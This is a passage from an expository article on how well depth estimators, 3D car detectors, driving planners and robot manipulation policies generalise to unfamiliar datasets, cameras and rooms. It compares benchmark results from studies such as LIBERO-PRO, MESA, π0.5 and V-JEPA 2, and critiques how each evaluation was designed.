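The usual score is the percentage of pixels whose estimate is within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance. Their metric model scored 95.3% on KITTI and 96.3% on NYUv2, the indoor dataset. On ETH3D, which has both indoor and outdoor scenes, it scored 91.7%, ahead of the next best model's 86.3%. An older model, UniDepth V1, scored higher on KITTI (97.8%) and NYUv2 (98.0%) but only 23.4% on ETH3D, so testing on just the first two datasets would have favoured the older model.

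A high score on one driving dataset also doesn't guarantee a high score on another. UniDepth V2 scored 96.8% on KITTI in the same comparison, but *X-Lens* (2026) reports that the model's large version scored 71% on KITTI-360. None of the seven models listed there did better.

*FoundationGeo* (2026) scored several models both ways, in metres and after fitting a scale and shift to each image. Here are two of them:

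| Test set | MoGe-2, in metres | MoGe-2, after fit | UniDepth V2, in metres | UniDepth V2, after fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI (driving) | 62.9 | 98.1 | 95.4 | 98.1 |
| DDAD (driving) | 73.0 | 92.5 | 77.6 | 90.9 |
| NYUv2 (rooms) | 96.1 | 98.6 | 92.8 | 98.6 |
| ETH3D (mixed) | 90.8 | 98.1 | 69.5 | 98.5 |
| HAMMER (tabletops) | 65.6 | 99.3 | 46.8 | 99.6 |

After the fit, the two models perform almost identically. For depth in metres, UniDepth V2 is far better than the other model on KITTI and far worse on ETH3D. The paper's own model is more consistent across datasets, scoring 94.9% on KITTI, 74.7% on DDAD and 69.6% on HAMMER. It averaged 80.8% over seven test sets, compared with 76.8% for MoGe-2.

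### Why the scale goes wrong

*FoundationGeo* attributes most of the remaining error to unfamiliar lenses. The test sets with poor scores had focal lengths between about 1,000 and 1,373 pixels, which were rare in its training data. To test this, the researchers rendered the same artificial scenes with a single focal length and with many. On DIODE, a dataset of indoor and outdoor scenes, the score was 55.2% without the rendered images, 63.9% with the single focal length and 69.7% with many. Varying the focal length helped, but more than half of the improvement came from adding images with only one, so something else in the images must have helped too.

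In *What the Averages Hide*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found evidence that the content of the picture also matters. They tested 11 recent models on 4,406 images from seven datasets. They ran seven of the models both with and without the true camera settings, for a total of 18 evaluations. They counted an image as a failure if fewer than half of its pixels were within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance. The best of the 18 failed on 7.7% of images. In 78.8% of all failures, the structure was intact and only the scale was wrong.

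In HAMMER, a robot arm filmed most of the scenes twice along the same path, once with objects on the table and once without them. Adding the objects reduced the average scale error of 10 of the 11 models. Both recordings used the same camera, so the lens can't explain the difference. A plausible reason is that a bare surface offers few clues to its size. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a blank wall, which could be one metre away or five.

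The models also tended to fail on the same images. When they had the true camera settings, 7.3% of the images caused at least six of the 11 to fail, and these were concentrated in HAMMER and DIODE. These two datasets supply 1,546 images from only 13 recorded scenes, so the failure rates are based on fewer independent scenes than the image count suggests. DDAD was in the training data of five of the 11 models, including the one from Lin and colleagues, so it was not an unseen dataset for them.

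More data may reduce the errors. In *MetricAnything*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained depth models on about 20 million images from more than 10,000 camera models and found that zero-shot accuracy rose steadily with the amount of data. Their first model receives a picture and the measured distances of about 1% of its pixels, and learns to predict the remaining distances. They then use it to train a second model that receives only the picture.

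The first model's scale could be corrected in practice, since many robots and cars carry a sensor that measures some distances directly. If the structure is right, one known length is in principle enough to correct the scale of the whole image. Unlike the fit to the test answers, this correction uses information the machine would have in operation.

### German detectors and American cars

A 3D detector draws a box around each car, giving its position, direction and size. In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) converted five driving datasets to one format and trained detectors on the lidar points in each. One dataset, KITTI, comes from Germany, and the other four are wholly or partly from the United States.

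The main score is average precision, where 100 is perfect. A detection counts only if the predicted and true boxes overlap by more than 70% of the volume they cover together, so the score is very sensitive to box size. A box with the right centre and direction that is 12% too small in every dimension has an overlap of 0.88³, or 68%, and counts as a miss. If the boxes are compared from above, ignoring height, the overlap is 77% and the same box counts as a hit.

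The table gives the 3D scores of one detector, PointRCNN, on cars of moderate difficulty:

| | KITTI to Waymo | Waymo to KITTI | Argoverse to KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.3 | 13.2 | 31.4 |
| Average size difference added to each predicted box | 13.1 | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| Fine-tuned on resized source cars | 49.4 | 47.1 | 40.5 |
| Fine-tuned on ten labelled target scenes | 55.3 | 51.8 | 42.8 |
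| True size given for each detected car | 63.0 | 60.6 | 51.0 |
| Trained on the target dataset | 67.9 | 68.9 | 68.9 |

Without correction, the detector trained in Germany scored 12.3 on Waymo, 56 points below the one trained on Waymo. Most of the gap arose because the detector found the cars but drew boxes the size of those in its training data. When Wang and colleagues tested on KITTI and relaxed the overlap requirement to below 40%, the detectors trained elsewhere did about as well as the local one. At the time, the best-selling vehicle in the United States was a pickup truck about five metres long, while Germany's was a four-metre Volkswagen Golf.

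To correct this, Wang and colleagues calculated the difference in average car length, width and height between the two datasets. They resized every car in the source data by that amount, along with the lidar points inside its box, and fine-tuned the detector on the altered scenes. This recovered two thirds of the performance lost in going from KITTI to Waymo. Adding the difference to the detector's output worked badly because the detector already adjusts its boxes partway towards the size of the cars in the new data, so adding the full difference overshoots.

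Wang and colleagues call car size the dominant cause of the gap. That is convincing for KITTI and Waymo, where supplying the true sizes removed 85% to 91% of it. For detectors trained on Argoverse and tested on KITTI, the true sizes removed only about half of the gap, and the resized training data removed about a quarter. Argoverse was recorded in Miami and Pittsburgh, so correcting for car size does not work equally well for every American dataset.

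### Is a corrected model still zero-shot?

The resized detector isn't zero-shot by Kirk and colleagues' strict definition, because in the main experiments the average sizes came from the target dataset's labels and the detector was trained further to match them. In practice, though, the correction needs only three numbers. Wang and colleagues also tried car sales data, which a company could look up before recording any streets in the new country.

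The focal length comes with the camera, and average car sizes are available before deployment, but the scale and shift used to score MiDaS can be calculated only with the ground-truth depth for that image.

*FoundationGeo* compared its training cameras with those of the test sets, then rendered training images to fill the gap. The training data included no test images, but the choice of test sets influenced which images were rendered. The model may therefore score better on those datasets than it would on images from a camera that the rendering didn't account for.

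### From Boston and Singapore to Delft and Oxford

In *Less is More*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several vision-language models on the nuScenes recordings from Boston and Singapore. The resulting planner, Max-V1, receives one image from the front camera and outputs the car's position at half-second intervals for the next five seconds. They tested it without further training on the View-of-Delft dataset from the Netherlands and a sample of the Oxford RobotCar dataset, which were recorded with different vehicles and cameras from those used for nuScenes.

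The planner often predicted a sensible route at the wrong speed, so Yang and colleagues also scored a rescaled version, multiplying the predicted positions by the factor λ that brought them closest to the true path. If the car really moved 10, 20 and 30 metres ahead and the model predicted 12, 24 and 36, then λ is 0.83 and the rescaled error is zero. But the original prediction would have put the car six metres too far forward by the third position, possibly into the vehicle in front.

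These are the errors in metres, averaged over the first three seconds, for three versions of the planner built on different base models:

| Base model | nuScenes test | Oxford, as predicted | Oxford, rescaled | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 1.01 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.93 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-SFT | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 1.02 |

Only the unscaled predictions are zero-shot results, because the scale factor λ depends on the true path. Yang and colleagues report both scores and describe the rescaled one as supplementary. The two scores differ greatly for the second model, which has the highest error of the three before rescaling but is level with the first afterward.

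One would expect this planner to struggle with speed, because a single picture doesn't show how fast the car is moving and the planner receives no speed reading. It has to infer a likely speed from the scene, so it faces concept shift if drivers in two cities take similar-looking streets at different speeds. In Delft, the version built on MiMo had the most accurate paths but needed the largest reduction in speed. Yang and colleagues suggest that it had learned faster driving from the American and Singaporean data.

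They also treat a λ close to 1 as a sign that the model has adapted its speed to the new place. But the formula defines λ for a single path, while the table gives one value per model. If that value is an average, a model that needed 0.8 on half its paths and 1.2 on the other half would appear to have a perfect 1.0.

The errors on Oxford are 0.20 to 0.48 metres higher than on nuScenes, but no version was trained on Oxford for comparison, so the transfer loss is unknown. Yang and colleagues ran each experiment once, and the Oxford clips mostly show simple driving, such as going forward and stopping. The error of the constant-velocity rule on the same clips would have shown how hard the test was.

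## Altering simulated robot tasks one factor at a time

When a planner trained in Boston and Singapore drives in Oxford, the streets, the car, the camera and the local drivers change at once, and its extra error could come from any of them. In a simulator, a researcher can take a task that a policy has mastered, change one factor, such as the position of a bowl or the angle of a camera, and run the task again. If the success rate falls, that factor is the cause. The fall is still a source-to-target drop, though, so it can partly reflect a harder task. Moving the bowl to the edge of the arm's reach, for example, makes the task harder for any policy.

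### A test that repeats the training tasks

Most of these experiments alter LIBERO, a simulated benchmark from 2023 in which a robot arm does small household jobs, such as putting a can of soup in a basket. Policies usually train on demonstrations of 40 tasks, in four suites of ten, and then attempt the same tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the objects, scenes and instructions are identical in training and testing. Only the starting positions differ, by amounts almost too small to see. LIBERO is therefore an in-domain test, and vision-language-action models commonly score above 90% on it.

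Zhou and colleagues applied five changes to these tasks. They restyled the objects, moved them, reworded the instruction, replaced the surroundings, or asked for a different task in the same scene. For the different tasks, they used only objects and actions that appear in the training set. They tested OpenVLA, an open-source model, and two models from the company Physical Intelligence, π0 and π0.5. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among the four suites. (A few of the published averages differ from the task-by-task results by up to ten points, which doesn't affect the pattern.)

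| | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 93–99% | 82–98% | 93–98% |
| Restyled objects | 81–98% | 79–95% | 92–98% |
| Reworded instruction | 96–98% | 82–97% | 93–97% |
| New surroundings | 0–98% | 27–60% | 46–73% |
| Moved objects | 0% | 0% | 8–38% |
| Different task | 0% | 0% | 0–1% |

The paper's headline claim, that success falls from over 90% to 0%, is accurate for OpenVLA and π0 under two of the five changes. Restyling and rewording did little harm to any of the three policies. New surroundings had mixed effects. OpenVLA, for example, scored 98% on one suite and 0% on another.

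π0.5's success with moved objects also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. It succeeded in more than half of its attempts on nine of the 40 tasks, often in nearly every attempt, and failed every attempt on 25. How far the objects were moved may explain part of this difference. When Zhou and colleagues moved objects gradually farther, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 dropped to zero beyond 0.2 simulator length units, while π0.5 still sometimes succeeded at up to 0.4.

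### The case for memorisation

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the policies replay memorised movements. Their most direct evidence comes from the task of putting salad dressing in a basket. When they replaced the dressing with alphabet soup, the robot made the same movement and tried to pick up the soup. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", it still put the dressing in the basket. The high scores on reworded instructions therefore don't show that the policies understand synonyms, because a policy that ignores the instruction would also score well.

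A policy can succeed on its training data while ignoring the instruction. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *APT* that each demonstration pairs many images and actions with a single instruction, so the images are far more varied than the language. If the images are usually enough to predict the action, training does little to teach the policy to use the instruction. For a policy that ignores the instruction, a new instruction in a familiar scene is concept shift, because the correct action changes but the input the policy uses does not.

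This also explains an apparent conflict with the results on road users. Stoler and colleagues found that forecasters handled new combinations of familiar contexts much better than unfamiliar contexts. The different tasks in LIBERO-PRO also combine familiar objects and actions, yet all three policies failed on them. A forecaster's input includes the new combination, but a policy that ignores the instruction can't detect what has changed.

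### Seven factors and 10,030 tasks

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered the same 40 tasks on a much larger scale. They varied the layout, camera, arm's starting pose, instruction wording, lighting, background and image noise. They generated 14,000 altered tasks, then removed those that all or most of their baseline policies could solve, leaving 10,030.

In their tests of ten policies, changing the camera reduced success by 62 points on average, and changing the starting pose reduced it by 60. Noise reduced it by 40 points, layout and light by about 30 each, wording by 25 and background by 23. These averages depend on how strongly the researchers varied each factor. Doubling the camera's distance is not the same size of change as replacing the tabletop texture, so the ranking applies only to this benchmark's settings.

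A second camera on the arm's wrist made policies more robust. OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, succeeded in 59.7% of attempts when the outside camera moved. A version trained without the wrist camera succeeded in only 16.8%, although the two had scored almost the same on the standard test. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the outside camera, three policies still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts. The wrist camera's close view changes less under different lighting, which helps to explain why lighting changes affected some policies so little.

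Their other experiments support the memorisation interpretation. Adding unfamiliar objects to the table barely affected several policies, but moving the target object sharply reduced success. On the suite of object-placing tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction as with the original one. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the robot usually fetched the original object.

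### When the test's changes enter training

Fei and colleagues then trained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 recordings from altered scenes, which raised its score on LIBERO-Plus from 67.9% to 79.6%. They made the recordings by replaying the actions from LIBERO's original demonstrations in the altered scenes and keeping the successful runs. The original movement is still correct if only the light or the camera has changed, but it may fail if the target object has moved or the arm starts from another pose. The training data therefore covered cameras, light, backgrounds, noise, wording and extra objects, but not moved targets or new starting poses.

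By 2026, some policies scored higher on LIBERO-Plus without these altered recordings. Lin, He and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-WAM*, report 84.5% for π0.5 after fine-tuning on standard LIBERO alone. They raised this to 86.3% by also training it to predict how the scene would change over the next moments. These are the success rates by factor:

| Factor changed | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT with altered scenes | π0.5 | π0.5 with added prediction |
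|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 55.6% | 92.8% | 69.4% | 66.0% |
| Starting pose | 21.7% | 30.3% | 75.3% | 82.0% |
| Noise | 78.6% | 89.3% | 84.3% | 88.3% |
| Layout | 68.7% | 77.6% | 86.2% | 88.3% |
| Wording | 81.0% | 85.8% | 82.6% | 86.5% |
| Light | 92.7% | 94.9% | 96.7% | 96.8% |
| Background | 91.0% | 93.9% | 96.8% | 96.0% |
| All tasks | 67.9% | 79.6% | 84.5% | 86.3% |

After training on altered scenes, OpenVLA-OFT scored 92.8% on new camera viewpoints. Fei and colleagues varied the viewpoint in training and placed the test cameras 5 degrees away from the training cameras. The score therefore measures generalisation to new values of a familiar factor, like Procgen's new levels from a familiar generator, rather than to a factor that was constant in training. This is useful if the policy will be used with cameras within the trained range. The arm's starting pose was still held constant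 in training, and on new poses the policy improved only to 30.3%. The overall score of 79.6% combines both kinds of test.

π0.5 was fine-tuned only on the standard scenes, but it had previously trained on a large collection of robot recordings, in which cameras and starting poses presumably varied. The best policy in the comparison without such pretraining scored 79.2%. Readers therefore can't tell which changes were new to a policy from a label such as "trained only on LIBERO" unless the label also covers pretraining.

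LIBERO-PRO's two hardest changes, moved objects and different tasks, remained difficult. Xu and colleagues tried to stop policies from learning to ignore instructions by first training the part of the model that produces actions to work from images alone, and introducing language only afterwards. Their best version averaged 27% across the two changes, compared with 11% for π0.5. It scored 62% under each change on the suite about spatial relations, but no more than 24% on the other three suites.

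### A reasoning model that moves the arm

In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) obtained much higher scores on those two changes with a different kind of policy. They started from Qwen3.8-27B, a general model that reads text and images and reasons in words before answering. At each step, the policy receives camera images and the arm's position, reasons about the task, and outputs the gripper's next movement in centimetres and radians. Standard control software converts this movement into joint angles.

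The model learned by trial and error in the simulator, without demonstrations. It made eight attempts from the same starting point, and training reinforced whatever it had written in the successful ones. If all eight failed, it learned nothing from them. This was a serious obstacle on LIBERO's suite of long tasks, where the untrained model succeeded in 0.4% of attempts, so only about 3% of groups of eight would contain a success. Tang and colleagues therefore trained the model on the other three suites first. It then solved 39.0% of the long tasks without having practised any of them, so those tasks could be added to its training.

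The finished model scored 74.4% on standard LIBERO, up from 1.6% before training. The table compares it with π0.5, whose scores on the altered tasks come from Zhou and colleagues:

| | π0.5 | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard LIBERO | 96.9% | 74.4% |
| Reworded instruction | 95.8% | 73.3% |
| Restyled objects | 96.0% | 60.2% |
| Swapped object positions | 20.8% | 57.5% |
| Different task, same scene | 0.75% | 57.4% |

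The imitation-trained policy is better when the movement it learned is still correct, but the reasoning model is far better when the correct movement changes. Even then, the reasoning model fails more than 40% of the time. Its score also fell 14 points when objects were restyled and 36.5 points on LIBERO-Plus with a new starting pose.

Tang and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from reasoning about a task instead of imitating demonstrations. The comparison can't establish this, because the two policies also differ in size, pretraining and how they control the arm. Reasoning does matter to the reasoning model's performance, since its score on standard LIBERO fell from 74.4% to 21.9% when Tang and colleagues reduced the amount of reasoning before each move. Reasoning also slows the robot, taking about 4.3 seconds per move on fast hardware.

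Without further training by Tang and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 80.6% on standard LIBERO through the same interface at its highest reasoning setting. General models may therefore already have much of the required ability. After further training in simulation on two other tasks, the Qwen model succeeded in 18 of 30 trials of those tasks on a real two-armed robot that was new to it.

### New tasks and new rooms

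LIBERO's variants mostly keep the original scenes. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LocoManiLab*, tested twelve policies on a simulated humanoid robot that has to walk as well as handle objects. Their benchmark has 234 tasks in kitchens, living rooms, bedrooms, bathrooms and offices. Some are single actions and others chain up to four actions together. Each policy trained on 100 of the tasks, and the researchers tested it on those, on 123 new tasks in familiar scenes, and on 11 new tasks in new scenes. They also repeated the familiar tasks with altered textures, lighting and cameras. These are the average success rates of three leading policies:

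| | XR-1 | DM0.5 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 80.2% | 77.9% | 67.7% |
| Familiar tasks, strongest visual changes | 55.0% | 62.8% | 56.5% |
| New tasks, familiar scenes | 25.2% | 16.6% | 13.3% |
| New tasks, new scenes | 8.2% | 15.5% | 11.8% |

XR-1 was the best policy on new tasks in familiar scenes, but its score still fell 55 points, more than twice its drop under the strongest visual changes. Task length doesn't fully explain this, because the score fell by a similar amount on single actions (85.2% to 23.7%) and on chains of actions (75.1% to 26.1%). The new tasks may still be harder in other ways, and no policy was trained on them for comparison.

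No policy averaged above 15.5% in the new scenes, but we can learn little from this about the effect of the scenes because the tasks were new as well. Wang and colleagues describe the test as measuring the combined effect. The 11 tasks also differ from those the policies attempted in familiar scenes. DM0.5, which averaged 15.5%, succeeded in 34% of attempts at the five chained tasks and failed every attempt at the six single actions. Wang and colleagues suggest that chained demonstrations give a policy more varied experience. With so few tasks, the result could also depend on which ones happened to be in the test.

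Testing familiar tasks in a new scene separates the effect of the scene from that of the task. CALVIN, a 2022 benchmark, does this with four simulated rooms, each containing a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a switch and some coloured blocks. The 34 tasks are the same in every room, but the textures and the positions of the fixtures differ. In the hardest setting, a policy trains in three rooms and is tested in the fourth. In another, it trains and is tested only in the fourth room, which provides the baseline for calculating transfer loss.

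CALVIN isolates the effect of changing the room, but textures and fixtures change together, so it can't show which aspect of the room causes problems. Perhaps for this reason, *MESA* (Wilcox, Chang and colleagues, 2026) lists CALVIN among the benchmarks that lack controlled tests outside the training distribution.

### Making the instruction necessary

Wilcox and colleagues designed MESA so that a policy can't succeed by ignoring language. Every scene contains extra objects that make several tasks possible, and the picture alone doesn't reveal which one to do. When they gave π0.5 random instructions, its success rate fell substantially.

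Wilcox and colleagues fine-tuned each policy on 70 tasks with one arm and tested it on five sets of tasks. π0.5 succeeded in 62.8% of attempts on the training tasks, 55.4% with new examples of familiar objects, 46.7% with new combinations of familiar steps, and 26.4% with new kinds of object. Its success rate rose to 68.6% with objects in new positions, but only because that set contains an easier selection of tasks. On the same tasks, policies generally did worse with objects in new positions than in the original ones.

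MESA also records when a robot completes the wrong task. If S is the rate of correct completions and D the rate at which the robot completes one of the other possible tasks, the language-following rate is S / (S + D). A robot that does the right task in 30% of attempts and a wrong one in 10% has a rate of 75%. For π0.5 the rate was 87.6% on the training tasks but 44.1% with new kinds of object, where it completed a wrong task more often than the right one. It could often carry out a task but misunderstood which one the instruction described. It tended to confuse objects that look alike, such as peaches and apples.

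GPT-6.1 Sol, a general model, did not show this weakness. It attempted MESA's two-armed tasks without training on them, using a tool that let it set gripper positions. It succeeded in 41.2% of attempts on the set that the other policies had trained on. With new kinds of object, it succeeded in 52.4%, compared with 18.6% for π0.5. Like the reasoning model, it was too slow for real-time use, as its reasoning typically took 13 times as long as the robot's movements.

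### The simulator is a domain too

In all of these experiments, the policies that learned from demonstrations did so in the same simulator they were tested in. Wilcox and colleagues also tested three policies trained on real robots, without fine-tuning them on MESA's data. They matched the format of the images and actions and adjusted the simulated arm's controller to behave more like a real one. These policies completed between 0.23% and 1.77% of the tasks' intermediate steps.

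The tasks, simulated images and physics were all new to these policies, so their low success rates don't show that they can't generalise to new tasks. Wilcox and colleagues conclude only that the rates are too low to rank the policies reliably. The experiment therefore can't show whether scores in MESA agree with performance on real robots when policies haven't been fine-tuned in the simulator. With fine-tuning, MESA's ranking of five methods broadly matched a ranking from real robots.

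The choice of simulator makes a large difference. A version of π0.5 trained on the same collection of real recordings completed 28.0% of whole tasks on RoboLab, another simulated benchmark, according to the leaderboard figures that Tang and colleagues cite. The tasks differ, so graphics and physics don't explain the whole gap, but a policy that fails in one simulator won't necessarily fail in all of them.

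Simulation is a good way to find out which factors a policy depends on, because researchers can repeat the same task thousands of times and change one factor at a time. They can test only the factors that the designers thought of and the software can represent. For instance, they can't use a simulator with simplified contact forces to learn how a policy copes with a sticky drawer or a soft bag.

Single-factor tests also miss how changes interact. Suppose a policy keeps 80% of its usual successes under a new camera angle alone and 70% under new lighting alone. If the two effects were independent, it would keep 56% under both (0.8 × 0.7). Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times under each pair of six kinds of change, and it consistently did worse than it would have if the effects were independent. An unfamiliar kitchen changes the camera's view, the light, the objects and the layout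 together, so multiplying the results of separate tests would probably overestimate how well a policy would do there.

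## Running robots in rooms they have not seen

Testing a policy in a real, unfamiliar room requires taking a robot there, running it, and putting everything back after each attempt. This is slow, so most tests cover only a few rooms, and the policy's own developers usually run them.

### From 3 training homes to 104

Physical Intelligence developed π0.5, one of the policies in the simulated tests above, for household robots with two arms, a wheeled base and four cameras. Given an instruction such as "clean the bedroom", the model first outputs the next step as text, such as "pick up pillow", and then the movements for it. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) trained it on data that included about 400 hours of these robots doing chores in about 100 homes. In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, including lighter arms fixed to surfaces in other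 homes, various robots in laboratories, and captioned pictures from the web.

To measure the effect of the number of homes, Black and colleagues trained six versions on household-robot recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 places. They set the amount of training so that each version used the same number of unique samples. This separated the effect of variety from that of quantity, since the 104-place version would otherwise also have had the most data.

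The tests took place in mock kitchens and bedrooms that none of the six versions had seen. The robot had to put dishes in a sink, an object in a drawer and laundry in a basket, and make a bed. The average score generally rose with the number of places in the training data.

The experiment also included a control that robotics studies usually lack, a version trained partly on recordings from the test rooms. The 104-place version scored about the same as this control, so its transfer loss was close to zero. For these chores in these rooms, local recordings would have added little, and most of the remaining failures must have had causes other than unfamiliarity with the room. Black and colleagues mention cabinets that are physically hard for the robot to open, and the robot's tendency to open and close the same drawer several times.

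Two other versions skipped the varied first phase. One trained only on recordings from the test rooms and the other only on recordings from the 104 places, and both did significantly worse. A robot with broad training therefore did better in a room it had never seen than a robot that had trained only on recordings from that room. If the only local model had been the one that skipped the first phase, the transfer loss would have been negative, and readers might have concluded that local data are harmful.

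The scaling result doesn't show what a robot can learn from three homes alone, because the version with household-robot recordings from three places had already learned from fixed arms in many other homes during the broad first phase.

Each version attempted each of the four tasks ten times, with one location per task. With forty attempts per version, a true difference of ten points between the 104-place version and the control could easily go unnoticed. More attempts in the same four locations would reduce that uncertainty but would not show how well the versions perform elsewhere. Black and colleagues also tested the final model in three real homes, where it made ten attempts at each of three tasks, and found that its scores were similar to those in the mock rooms.

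All four tasks were in the training data, so the result concerns familiar chores in unfamiliar rooms. The scores also give credit for partial progress. In the dishes task, the robot earns a point for each of four dishes it picks up and another for each one it puts in the sink. If it picks up all four but drops one on the way, it scores 7 out of 8, or 88%, without finishing the job.

A separate test measured how often the robot picked the object named in the instruction from five on a counter. The named object was always farther away than the others, so a policy that couldn't interpret the instruction would be right at most about 20% of the time. Accuracy rose with the number of places in the training data, and rose faster for familiar kinds of object than for kinds absent from the robot data, such as a funnel or a pill bottle. Removing the web data made the robot significantly worse with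 the unfamiliar kinds, but didn't significantly change its performance on the four chores.

### How many rooms a single task needs

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) had already examined the same question for single-task policies. The researchers collected over 40,000 demonstrations by recording people using a hand-held gripper, which is easy to carry from place to place. They ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots.

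In the main experiment, they recorded two tasks, pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its pad, in 32 places with a different bottle or mouse in each. They trained policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or all 32 of these pairs of place and object, then tested them in eight new places with new objects. Scores ran from 0 to 1, with partial credit for each step. The shortfall from a perfect score followed an approximate power law:

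1 − score ≈ β · N^α

N is the number of pairs, and α is negative, so each doubling of N removes about the same fraction of the remaining shortfall.

Adding demonstrations without adding places soon stopped helping. With 8, 16 and 32 pairs, improvement stopped at about 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations, or about 50 per pair. This resembles Zheng's theoretical result that each domain needs a fixed minimum number of samples, however many domains there are.

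The researchers then used 32 pairs and 50 demonstrations per pair for two new tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Four people recorded all the data in one afternoon. In eight new places, the policies folded the towel in 87.5% of attempts and unplugged the charger in 90.0%, close to the 85.0% for pouring water and 92.5% for the mouse. Success rates varied between places, with standard deviations of 10 to 19 percentage points. Chance alone would produce much of this variation, because there were so few attempts in each place.

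Higher reliability would require far more places. The mouse policy scored 0.933, and the researchers estimate that reaching 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs, about 37 times as many as they had. They did not test this estimate, which extends a line fitted to six points. If some failures, such as gripper slips, have nothing to do with the variety of places, the score will level off before it reaches 0.99. The researchers acknowledge that the failure rate may have such a floor, but they had too few points to estimate it.

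As with π0.5, training in varied rooms helped only when combined with broader training. The water-pouring policy scored 0.90 with an image network pretrained on a large collection of pictures, and 0.03 when the same network started from random weights. So 32 rooms were enough to teach a simple task to a pretrained network, but this doesn't show that they would be enough for longer chores.

### A small policy with a point to aim for

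In *Contact-Anchored Policies*, Cui, Rayyan and colleagues (2026) also favour many places over long recordings. They collected 23 hours of demonstrations in 424 environments and trained separate policies for picking up objects, opening doors and drawers, and closing them. The model has only 52 million parameters and can run on a phone.

Each of these policies receives the position in space where the gripper should make contact, rather than a written instruction. For picking and opening, the training software finds the moment when the gripper's fingers stop closing against the object and marks the point between them. It then uses the recorded camera motion to work out where that point was in every earlier frame. When the robot runs, a person clicks on the object in its first image, or a vision-language model chooses the pixel, and a depth reading is used to convert the pixel into a position.

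The main tests used a wheeled robot called Stretch, in rooms and with objects that were not in the training data. The picking policy made 250 attempts at 25 objects in five scenes, while the other two each made 100 attempts on ten doors and drawers. These are the success rates:

| | Point chosen by a person | Point chosen by a model | Model's point, up to ten retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 83% | 81% | 90% |
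| Open | 81% | 80% | 91% |
| Close | 96% | 97% | 98% |

The last column is for a larger system, in which a second general model classifies each attempt as a success or a failure and triggers a retry after a failure. Most of the remaining failures occurred because this model classified a failed attempt as a success.

Supplying the contact point by hand removes part of the problem, because the policy no longer has to work out which object the user means. The point also helps with the movement. A closing policy that Cui and colleagues trained without it succeeded in 58% of attempts instead of 96%, even though an open door is easy to see. In these rooms, a model chose the point about as well as a person did. When simulated scenes had more objects on the table, policies using a model's chosen point picked up the wrong object more often, but the extra objects didn't affect policies given the correct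 point. π0.5 showed a similar weakness in simulated tests by Wilcox and colleagues.

On a Franka, a common research arm, the picking policy succeeded in 81% of attempts when a model chose the point. A version of π0.5 given the same object descriptions succeeded in 25%. The two policies used different grippers and cameras, and the comparison covered ten objects in one fixed setting. The smaller policy was also trained only to pick things up, while π0.5 accepts instructions for many tasks. The result shows that a narrow policy can be far better at its own task, but not that it generalises better overall.

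Cui and colleagues also sent the trained model and the test procedure to evaluators at UCLA, the research institute Ai2, and Hello Robot, which makes Stretch. Their results broadly matched the developers' own, which makes it less likely that the policy works only in its builders' laboratory. But all three institutions appear among the paper's affiliations, so the evaluations weren't fully independent.

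### Planning in two unfamiliar laboratories

The policies described so far learned to output actions by copying demonstrations. A robot can also learn a dynamics model, which predicts the result of an action, and use it to search for actions that lead to a goal. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in two laboratories that do not appear in their robot data.

A video network was first trained on more than a million hours of internet video to predict an internal description of the hidden parts of each clip. This network was then frozen, and a second one was trained on less than 62 hours of recordings from DROID, a public collection in which people operate Franka arms remotely. The recordings had no labels for the task or for whether the attempt succeeded. The second network receives the description of the current image, the arm's position and a proposed movement,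 and predicts the description of the next image.

A person gives the model a picture of the desired result. The planner samples many random sequences of movements, predicts where each would lead, and keeps the ones whose predicted descriptions are closest to that of the goal picture. It samples again around these and repeats this a few times. The robot makes only the first movement of the final plan, then takes a new image, and the planner starts again. Assran and colleagues limited each movement to about 13 centimetres because larger ones were uncommon in the training data, so the model's predictions for them would have been less reliable.

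The arm always reached a target position when it had no object to handle. These are the success rates for the harder tasks, averaged over the two laboratories, with ten attempts at each task in each laboratory:

| | Cup | Box |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp the object | 65% | 25% |
| Move while holding the object | 75% | 75% |
| Pick up and place the object | 80% | 65% |

The robot succeeded more often at picking up and placing an object than at grasping alone, even though the first task includes grasping. This is probably because the planner received three pictures for pick-and-place, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place, but only one for grasping. Somebody has to pose the scene to take these pictures, so the robot gets substantial help in the new room even though it gets no training there.

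The laboratories were new to the model, but the arm was of the same type as in the training data. Assran and colleagues compared the model with two others trained on DROID, not with one trained in the test laboratories, so the results don't show how much of the failure rate was due to the new laboratories. The tests also used only a cup and a box in two laboratories, which is narrow for a model meant to predict the effects of actions in general.

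### Letting the evaluators choose the task

In each of these studies, the developers chose the rooms, objects and tasks, and could have unintentionally chosen favourable ones. In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) let evaluators at seven institutions choose instead, with all of them using Franka arms in the DROID configuration.

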